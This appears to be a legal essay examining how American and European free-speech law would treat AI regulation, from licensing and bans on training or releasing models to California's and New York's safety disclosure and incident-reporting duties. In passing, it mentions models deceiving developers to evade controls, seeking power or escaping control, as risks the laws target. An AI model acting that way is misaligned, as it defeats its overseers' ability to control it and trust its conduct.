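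The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), shows how strong the presumption against the government is. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher use those words as the test for a classic prior restraint, meaning an outright ban on publication. Only one other justice signed Stewart's opinion, but nobody has found an easier test for the government to rely on.

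In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government an order blocking publication of an article. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, had planned to print Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Warren noted that the article contained current technical information, whereas the Pentagon Papers were historical, and that Congress had authorised such orders in the Act. He also reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but a wrong ruling against the government might help to cause a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights.

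The order in *The Progressive* lasted about six months. A newspaper then published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The case is therefore a weak precedent, since it rests on one district judge's decision. It also shows that an order against publication is useful only while nobody else has published. For model weights, one copy on a file-sharing network is enough to defeat such an order.

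### *Freedman* and administrative licensing

American courts are more tolerant of licensing systems that have strong procedures. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set conditions for any system of film licensing:

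1. The censor has the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
3. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
4. The court must decide promptly.

A licensing law also needs clear standards. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court reversed the conviction of a civil rights leader who had marched without a permit. The city could refuse a permit whenever "public welfare, peace, safety, health" or several other vague interests required it, so in practice officials could refuse anyone they disliked. The rules are looser if officials never consider content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit requirement for large events in parks without requiring the *Freedman* procedure, but it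 still required adequate standards and a way to appeal to a court.

Mark and Scher use this distinction to compare two ways of restricting dangerous AI. Their first example, approval regulation, requires a developer to show that a model is safe before training it, selling access to it or publishing its weights. They base this on how the US government certifies aircraft, approves medicines and licenses nuclear reactors. They expect courts to treat such a system as an administrative prior restraint, which would probably be upheld if it had clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify a refusal.

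Mark and Scher's other example is the government classifying sensitive findings about AI, even those made outside government, much as it does for nuclear weapons under the Atomic Energy Act. They think this would be a classic prior restraint, because academic papers are plainly speech and the government would be forbidding their publication. The government would then have to meet something like Stewart's standard with hard evidence of the danger, as it could for a hydrogen bomb. Enforcement would also be awkward. Prosecutors rarely charge people with leaking nuclear secrets, partly because a public trial may reveal more of them.

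Scientists can withhold results without any such law. Mark and Scher write that the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld findings on nuclear fission before the United States had a bomb programme. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made an error in measuring graphite and abandoned it for heavy water, which they could never get enough of. An AI company that keeps a discovery secret raises no First Amendment issue if the government has not ordered it to.

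The distinction between approval and classification is useful, but Mark and Scher are probably too confident about approval. They describe safety tests as largely content-neutral because the tests target conduct, such as a model's attempts to gain power or deceive its developers. They concede that tests for help with biological weapons would have to examine text, and that a court could then apply strict scrutiny. Good procedure would not be enough to uphold the law in that case, because *Freedman* governs how a censor reaches a decision, and the censor still needs a constitutional reason to refuse approval. Mark and Scher suggest modelling the tests on safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, to show that the law targets only the gravest risks. They also point out that training a model to pass a test can change its answers on unrelated subjects, which gives critics another reason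 to call the test censorship.

Speed is another difficulty. A film censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but testing a frontier model takes far longer. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in the race between US companies. A licence that takes several months could therefore be a serious burden even if the regulator grants it. The regulator would first have to set its standards, and US agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and take public comments. Mark and Scher worry that the tests would be out of date by the time the rule was final. They think exceptions for military matters, foreign affairs or emergencies might shorten the process.

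A president could not easily avoid these problems by acting without Congress. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher doubt that the Act could let the government stop a company from releasing a model. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, and AI licensing would qualify.

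### Europe and the AI Act

Article 10 of the Convention does not forbid prior restraints. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the Strasbourg court said they require "the most careful scrutiny", especially for news, which loses its value quickly. British judges had ordered two newspapers not to publish material from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The court accepted, by 14 votes to 10, the orders for the first year. It found a violation for the period after the book came out in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. An American judge would probably have refused the orders from the start.

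The Strasbourg court upheld a licensing decision too, in *Wingrove v. United Kingdom* (1996). The British film board had refused to certify a short video that it considered blasphemous, which made the video illegal to distribute. But the court requires licensing powers to have safeguards. In *Ekin v. France* (2001), it found that a French law allowing the interior minister to ban foreign publications set no clear conditions for a ban, and that review by the courts was too weak and slow. National constitutions can be stricter. Germany's Constitutional Court interprets the Basic Law's clause "there shall be no censorship" as an absolute ban on requiring works to be submitted for approval before publication.

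Under the EU's AI Act, a company can release a general-purpose model without a licence. The Act relies mainly on duties to document, assess and report on models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can also ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding. These measures are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

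The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

A provider that challenged a withdrawal in the EU courts would rely on Articles 11 and 16 of the Charter, which protect free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The Commission would have a fairly good case if it had tried milder measures first. Article 93 lets it act only where "necessary and appropriate", and a judge could easily use the article's list of options to ask why a smaller change to the model would not have been enough. The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission asks for measures against a systemic risk, but does not repeat those words for a withdrawal. A court could correct this weakness by requiring at least as much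 evidence for a withdrawal, since it is the harsher measure.

Withdrawal works best for a model that a company offers through an API, because the company can switch it off in Europe. If the company has published the weights, it can take down its own copy but cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. The Commission also cannot use its power over models on the EU market to stop a company from training a model that it has not placed there. Legislators who are worried about training itself, or about an irreversible release, therefore have a reason to want powers that the AI Act does not give.

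### Two proposals to stop a model earlier

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation for the most advanced AI. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The central power would let the government block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, which covered only blocking or deterring deployment. Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

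Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much broader law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process. According to the bill's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

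Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) criticises the bill's definitions. The bill also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Its sponsors said when they introduced it that today's models can already automate research. If that is right, the ban would cover models that people now use for ordinary work. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Stanton quotes a public affairs professor who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

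| Activity | Amodei's proposal | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Government may block a run that poses an unacceptable risk | Banned for superintelligence and for systems with a precursor trait; paused for other advanced systems |
| API access | Government may block a commercial release | Same bans; other advanced systems need federal approval after the pause |
| Open release | Blocked if it counts as a commercial release | Same bans and approval; possessing a banned system is also illegal |

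#### Blocking a dangerous model

The power to block training is Amodei's most drastic idea, but it may be the easiest to defend in an American court, because a training run inside a company communicates nothing. The developer would have to argue that the government may not suppress speech by stopping its preparation, and could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The government would answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, and did not apply a First Amendment test because the closure had nothing to do with books. An order to stop training because a model is learning to hack looks more like *Arcara*, but one based on the political opinions the model might express would look like censorship at any stage.

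Blocking API access affects speech more directly, because customers lose every answer the model would have given, including harmless ones. The government would also find it harder to show that it needed a complete block. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter answers, admit only verified customers at first and switch the model off if something goes wrong. An American judge applying strict scrutiny and a European judge at the necessity stage would both ask why those measures were not enough. The government could best reply that filters often fail, or that the model might escape the company's control.

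The government cannot rely on intervening after an open release, so blocking one is easier to justify, particularly if the model stays available through an API and users lose little access to its output. But Amodei's wording might not cover a university that gave its weights away, since that might not be a "commercial" release, and the government might have to stop the training instead. A statute could cover such cases by naming open release expressly, which would give a challenger a clear reason to ask a court whether weights are speech.

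Either kind of court would object to "unacceptable risk to the public" as the whole legal standard. The phrase is nearly as open-ended as the list of interests in the Birmingham permit law, and a European court would ask whether developers could foresee how officials would apply it. Amodei seems aware of this, since he wants a "well-defined administrative process" that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A workable statute would name the dangerous capabilities, set a deadline for each decision and let the developer challenge it quickly in court. A European judge would probably review a block on training mainly as a restriction on business and scientific research, which the Charter also protects, and would give the legislature some latitude in judging the danger.

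#### Banning superintelligence

Good procedures would not save the core of the Sanders-Casar bill, because nobody could apply for permission to build a superintelligence. Mark and Scher warn that outright bans on development come close to classic prior restraints if the First Amendment protects AI, but this may overstate the problem. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described prior restraints as orders that forbid particular communications in advance. A criminal law that punishes people after a trial is not normally a prior restraint. The ban is also arguably content-neutral, because it depends on what a system can do and not on the subjects it discusses.

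The government would then need to satisfy intermediate scrutiny, where the precursor traits are the bill's greatest weakness. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Court assumed that a ban on sex offenders using social media was content-neutral but struck it down because it cut them off from so much lawful speech. If the precursor clause covers today's general chatbots, a challenger could make the same argument for everyone who uses them. A ban limited to systems that could overpower human control would be much easier to defend.

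The ban on possession again raises the question of whether weights are speech. If they are only functional, Congress can ban possession of a file containing a superintelligence as it could a vial of smallpox. If they are speech, the government would be making it a crime to own a document, and a defendant could cite *Stanley v. Georgia*, which protected the possession of obscene films at home. The analogy would be poor, because a film does not act on the world by itself, but Paradis's theory would allow the defendant to make it.

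A European court would accept the aim of preventing human disempowerment and then compare the ban with a licensing system. The ban's sponsors would have to explain why an approval system like Amodei's could not prevent the same danger. They could answer that no test can reliably show that a superintelligence is safe, so any licence might approve a dangerous system. A judge might well accept that argument for superintelligence itself, but would find it less persuasive for a research assistant with one precursor trait.

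The pause is harder to defend because it has no fixed end. It lasts until the new department is running and has written its rules, so delays or a shortage of funds would prolong it. In *Cumhuriyet Vakfı v. Turkey* (2013), the Strasbourg court similarly criticised the lack of a time limit on a temporary order against a newspaper, which stayed in force for more than ten months. American developers would cite *Freedman*, since they would need approval from an office that could not yet grant it. Congress could answer much of this objection by setting a date for the pause to expire unless the department has begun to accept applications.

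## Duties to disclose safety information

A disclosure law interferes with a developer much less than a ban or a licensing requirement does, because the developer can still build and release the model. US courts still review it under the First Amendment, which also protects the choice to say nothing. How strict that review is depends largely on whether the court thinks the law requires the company to state facts about a product or to state its own opinions. European courts apply proportionality review and often treat a disclosure duty more as a limit on business freedom than as a limit on speech.

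### Three American standards

Courts apply strict scrutiny to disclosure duties by default, because a law that tells a company what to write about controls the content of its speech. They apply two less demanding standards to commercial speech, which in its narrowest sense means speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement.

The intermediate standard comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's utility regulator had banned electricity companies from advertising that promoted electricity use. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it. But the Court struck down the ban as more extensive than necessary because it also kept companies from promoting equipment that would save energy.

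The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because an advertiser has little constitutionally protected interest in withholding a plain fact. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

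*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made it harder to predict when *Zauderer* applies. California had required licensed pregnancy centres to post a notice about free or low-cost services available from the state, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. Although this disclosure was factual, the Court held that the requirement would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice had to appear in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages in some places. The majority added that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

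Lower courts have since struggled with the word "uncontroversial". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, because the warning did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that later rulings blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried food, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a developer could use the cancer cases to challenge a law that made it call its model dangerous. Some judges would go further and confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception, though this is a minority view.

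### *xAI v. Bonta*

The first test of these standards on an AI company concerns training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI systems released to the public since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind each system. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists. They include:

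- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number and types of data points, which the developer may give in ranges
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

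California's AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), the state's attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short disclosure the next day. It argued that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. California replied that xAI had no standing to sue. Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for the Central District of California, disagreed. xAI had complied only in part and clearly wanted to say no more, while the state had not promised to leave it alone, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports.

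xAI won nothing else. On March 4, 2026, Bernal refused to suspend the law. He began by asking whether AB 2013 makes companies address the public or only report to the government. It makes them address the public, and Ninth Circuit precedent requires strict scrutiny for such duties unless they concern commercial speech. Bernal thought this one probably did, because the summaries help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's. xAI had argued that the law was really aimed at biased data, and so at the opinions its models express. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggests a plan to censor models over their data.

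Of the two lenient standards, Bernal applied *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but cautioned that evidence might later show that they are of little use or that California asks for more than it needs. xAI had therefore shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood of success a company must show to have a law suspended.

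The trade secret claim failed because it was too abstract, since xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Sokhansanj thinks the law's retroactive reach helps xAI, because a company can more easily argue that it expected secrecy for models it built before the law existed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody can comply without revealing secrets.

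xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. xAI again asked for strict scrutiny and argued that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals which data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California defended the summaries as factual information about a product, which deserves more lenient review. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends, Popular AI adds, citing Reuters. The court had not ruled by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force meanwhile, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court.

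Forrest's question is difficult for California, because a buyer could make some use of almost any fact about a product. Swift (2026) reports in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* that xAI compares its data to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters call the summary an "ingredient label". Ingredient labels don't name suppliers, but AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of their data. If California wants names, xAI has a point. But the summary that OpenAI posted lists only broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. If California accepts summaries like that, the burden on xAI is tiny, but consumers learn very little, which makes it harder for the state to show that the law does some good, as *Central Hudson* requires.

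The ruling matters for other AI laws mainly because of the standard it sets. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, companies could use the decision to challenge SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief for California, expects the state to win. But Transformer notes that even Bernal's intermediate standard gives companies a better basis for suing. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises another brief on California's side, which argues that courts should relax their review of any law that helps the public get accurate information about products. The Knight Institute normally defends free speech against the government, so its position suggests that a disclosure law can serve listeners as well as burden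 a speaker.

### Reports on content moderation and climate

The Ninth Circuit has already blocked part of a disclosure law for technology companies. California's AB 587 required large social media platforms to send the attorney general reports for publication. Each platform had to state whether and how it defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how it handled such posts. The lower court applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they required companies to take positions on contested political topics. It suggested that a state could still require platforms to publish their existing moderation policies. The blocked provisions also covered statistics on posts the companies had acted on, presumably because companies had to count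 the posts by the state's categories. In February 2025 California settled the case and gave up enforcing those provisions.

New York passed a similar law, and X sued over that too. Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in August 2026 and held that the law does not violate the First Amendment. Federal judges in New York follow the Second Circuit rather than the Ninth, and the Second Circuit has long applied *Zauderer* to disclosures unrelated to deception, such as calorie counts on restaurant menus. A challenge to SB 53 would go to the Ninth Circuit and a challenge to the RAISE Act to the Second, so courts could treat the two AI laws differently even though they require much the same things.

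The Ninth Circuit's latest ruling concerns climate reports. California's SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies above $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Business groups sued, and a district judge refused to block either law. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit partly reversed that decision. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the result:

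| Required report | What it covers | Ninth Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 emissions | Sources the company owns or controls | California may enforce it |
| Scope 2 emissions | Electricity, heating and cooling the company buys | California may enforce it |
| Scope 3 emissions | Other indirect emissions, from suppliers to customers | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risk | The company's own exposure to climate change | Probably unconstitutional |

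Five months before this ruling, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. The ruling on financial risk reports fits that advice, because the reports require a company to predict how climate change will affect its business. The ruling on Scope 3 emissions fits less neatly, because emissions are numbers. But a company can measure its own fuel use, whereas it usually has to estimate Scope 3 emissions from what its suppliers and customers do. The results suggest that a state is safest when it asks about things a company controls and can check for itself. That would be a problem for AI safety laws, because the risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on what people outside the company do with a model.

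### SB 53 and the RAISE Act, duty by duty

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a danger such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. No company appears to have challenged either law on free speech grounds, but the cases above provide a basis for estimating how each duty would fare in court.

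A court might decide that none of these duties concern commercial speech, and so apply strict scrutiny to all of them. Bernal classified AB 2013 as a law on commercial speech because it helps people choose between products, but catastrophic risk falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the developer. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets may not care whether the same model could help someone else make a pathogen. California could answer that businesses and public agencies ask about safety before they adopt a model. It could also argue that *NIFLA* expressly left health and safety warnings alone, although those warnings usually protect the buyer.

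#### Safety frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it responds to incidents. The law leaves the content of these policies to the company. The duty therefore resembles a requirement to publish existing policies, which the *X Corp.* judges said they might accept. Several large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had published such frameworks before any law required them.

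A developer with no such policy would have a stronger objection, because it would have to write a framework on topics the state chose and explain where it draws the line between acceptable and dangerous models. The Ninth Circuit objected to something similar when California required platforms to report how they define hate speech. The comparison is imperfect, because hate speech rules concern other people's opinions, while a framework mostly concerns the company's own engineering. California would probably win a challenge to the framework requirement if it keeps accepting whatever thresholds a company chooses.

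SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. This requirement regulates conduct, so it is easier to defend, but it gives developers a reason to write vague promises.

#### Risk assessments

SB 53 requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. These are facts about a product, so if *Zauderer* covers any part of SB 53, it should cover these disclosures. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

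SB 53's requirement that developers publish summaries of their risk assessments is the publication duty most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court applied strict scrutiny because the companies had to "opine on" the risk. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer's conclusion that its model is unlikely to help terrorists, and the ruling on climate risk reports makes that more likely. California could reply that SB 53 only requires companies to summarize assessments they made under their own frameworks, and that assessing harm to children from online content involves judging speech, unlike a laboratory test.

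A legislature could make a disclosure requirement much easier to defend as factual by limiting it to test results and leaving out the developer's conclusions. The law could require a developer to publish which tests it ran, who ran them and how the model scored, and let readers decide whether the score is alarming. This would lose some useful information, because a score on a biology test means little to most people without an expert's explanation.

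Experts could also learn something about safety from training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has removed it. AB 2013 requires developers to explain how and why they cleaned their data, but a high-level summary could give outsiders only the company's word that it had removed the material.

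#### Incident reports

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Most incidents that SB 53 covers are events, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death. Reports of these events state what happened and when, much like a manufacturer's report of a dangerous defect.

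A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Engineers could disagree about whether a model was deceptive or merely made a mistake, so reporting this requires some judgment. Even so, incident reporting is probably the legally safest duty in the two laws, because the state needs the information quickly and has no other way to get it.

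#### Reports to officials

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using frontier models inside the company. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. This confidentiality helps the state because the company does not have to say anything to its customers or reveal secrets to competitors. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve that reduces the risk of a claim like xAI's.

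A duty to report confidentially is still subject to First Amendment review, though. The assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were confidential, and the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny anyway. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the attorney general, even though the state had promised to keep the names secret. That case concerned freedom of association, which is harmed when donors fear exposure, and an AI company has no comparable fear about its test results. But the case shows that a court may ask whether officials use the reports they collect. California would need to show that someone at the Office of Emergency Services reads the summaries and can act on them.

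### The AI Act's documentation and reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires similar information but makes providers give more of it to officials. Unless an exemption for open-source models applies, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and give businesses that build on their models the information those businesses need. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

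In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out these duties in more detail. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework and a report on each model, and sends both to the AI Office. The developer has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

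The EU is more demanding about training data. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used, following the Commission's template. The template asks large companies to name the top 10% of web domains they scraped, by amount of content, which is much more specific than the summaries developers have posted in California. The EU also has a different purpose, which is mainly to let copyright owners find out whether a company has used their work. A European court would accept this aim as protecting the rights of others, without needing to ask whether consumers benefit.

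### Forced statements, business freedom and trade secrets in Europe

European law has no strong equivalent of the American right not to speak. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), Swedish courts had convicted a professor of misusing his office because he refused to let two other researchers examine his data on children with attention disorders. The Strasbourg court did not rule out that Article 10 of the Convention protects a right to stay silent, but held that it did not protect him, partly because the data belonged to his university. A developer owns its test results, so it has a better argument than the professor did, but the court would still have to recognise the right.

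Germany's Constitutional Court considered forced statements more directly in 1997, when tobacco companies challenged the health warnings on cigarette packets. Because the warnings named the European Community's health ministers as their source, the court treated them as someone else's opinion printed by the companies, and reviewed the duty as a limit on the freedom to carry on a business. It upheld the warnings because protecting health clearly outweighed such a mild restriction. Attribution also mattered in Canada, where the Supreme Court had objected to unattributed tobacco warnings in *RJR-MacDonald* two years earlier. The German reasoning could apply to a fixed warning about AI in a regulator's name, but it cannot apply to a safety framework, which is useful only if it states the developer's own views.

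The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted very intrusive warnings. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), it upheld combined picture and text warnings covering 65% of the front and back of a cigarette packet. It found that the EU legislature had not gone beyond what was appropriate and necessary, and that companies had enough space left for their brands. But the scientific evidence on smoking was overwhelming, and a court might be less willing to uphold a warning about a catastrophe that has not happened.

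AI companies would probably rely more on the Charter's protection of business freedom, which is fairly weak. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice said that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways. It upheld a rule that made a sports broadcaster share short news extracts with rivals and charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access. Trade secrets get more specific protection. Under the AI Act, officials must keep the information they receive confidential, and the training data summary should take account of trade secrets.

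EU courts can uphold a duty to publish even when a company objects that the information is confidential. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish a searchable archive of their advertisements. Amazon challenged its designation as one of these platforms, arguing in part that the resulting duties violated its business freedom and exposed confidential information. The EU's General Court, which hears such challenges before they can reach the Court of Justice, dismissed the case in November 2025.

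If an EU country copied SB 53, the dispute would probably be about necessity. The developer would propose sending its safety framework and risk assessments to a regulator in confidence instead, as signatories of the EU's code already do. The government would have to explain what publication adds. Its best answer is that outside scientists can find mistakes in a published assessment that a small government office would miss. This is persuasive for test methods and results but much weaker for details that would help someone attack the model.

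## How much evidence of catastrophic risk courts demand

A government that requires tobacco warnings can cite past victims, but one that legislates against catastrophic AI risk cannot. No mass killing is known to have involved a weapon that an AI model helped to make, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Salib argues that safety rules must take effect well before a model could do irreversible harm, so waiting for proof could defeat the purpose of the law. But if courts accepted speculation as enough evidence, a government could restrict almost any speech by predicting a severe enough harm.

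### Violent video games and cable television

In 2005 California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing psychological studies. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, applied strict scrutiny and required the state to identify an "actual problem". He wrote that ambiguous proof would not be enough because California "bears the risk of uncertainty".

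Scalia found that the studies mostly showed correlation, and that the effects they measured were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". A psychologist whose research California relied on had testified that the effects were about the same as those of violence on television, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons had them too. California had not restricted cartoons, and Scalia thought this omission was enough to defeat the law because it suggested that the state was singling out a medium it disliked.

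Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but only because its terms were imprecise. He warned judges against assuming that a new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing", and thought legislators might be better placed to assess it. Scalia replied in a footnote that the state had plainly failed strict scrutiny if Alito was not sure whether games differed from other media in a way that mattered.

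California had based its argument about prediction on the *Turner* cases, which concerned a 1992 federal law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. Congress feared that cable companies would drop the stations, which would lose viewers and advertising and might close. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. The government still had to show that the harm was real and not merely conjectural, and the Court sent the case back because the record contained too little evidence that stations were in danger.

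After 18 months of further fact-finding, the Court upheld the law five to four in 1997. The evidence still conflicted, but the majority asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. The Court said in *Turner* that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2011) because Congress is better equipped to gather and evaluate large amounts of data.

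The Foundation contrasts this with an even weaker demand in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). The Court upheld a ban on selling magazines with nude pictures to minors, although it accepted that no study had demonstrated a causal link to harm. New York needed only a rational basis because the magazines were obscene for minors and therefore unprotected. Scalia distinguished both precedents in *Brown* because violent games were protected speech and California's law was content-based. A state could therefore win or lose on the same evidence about AI, depending on how the judge classified the law and so which of the three standards applied.

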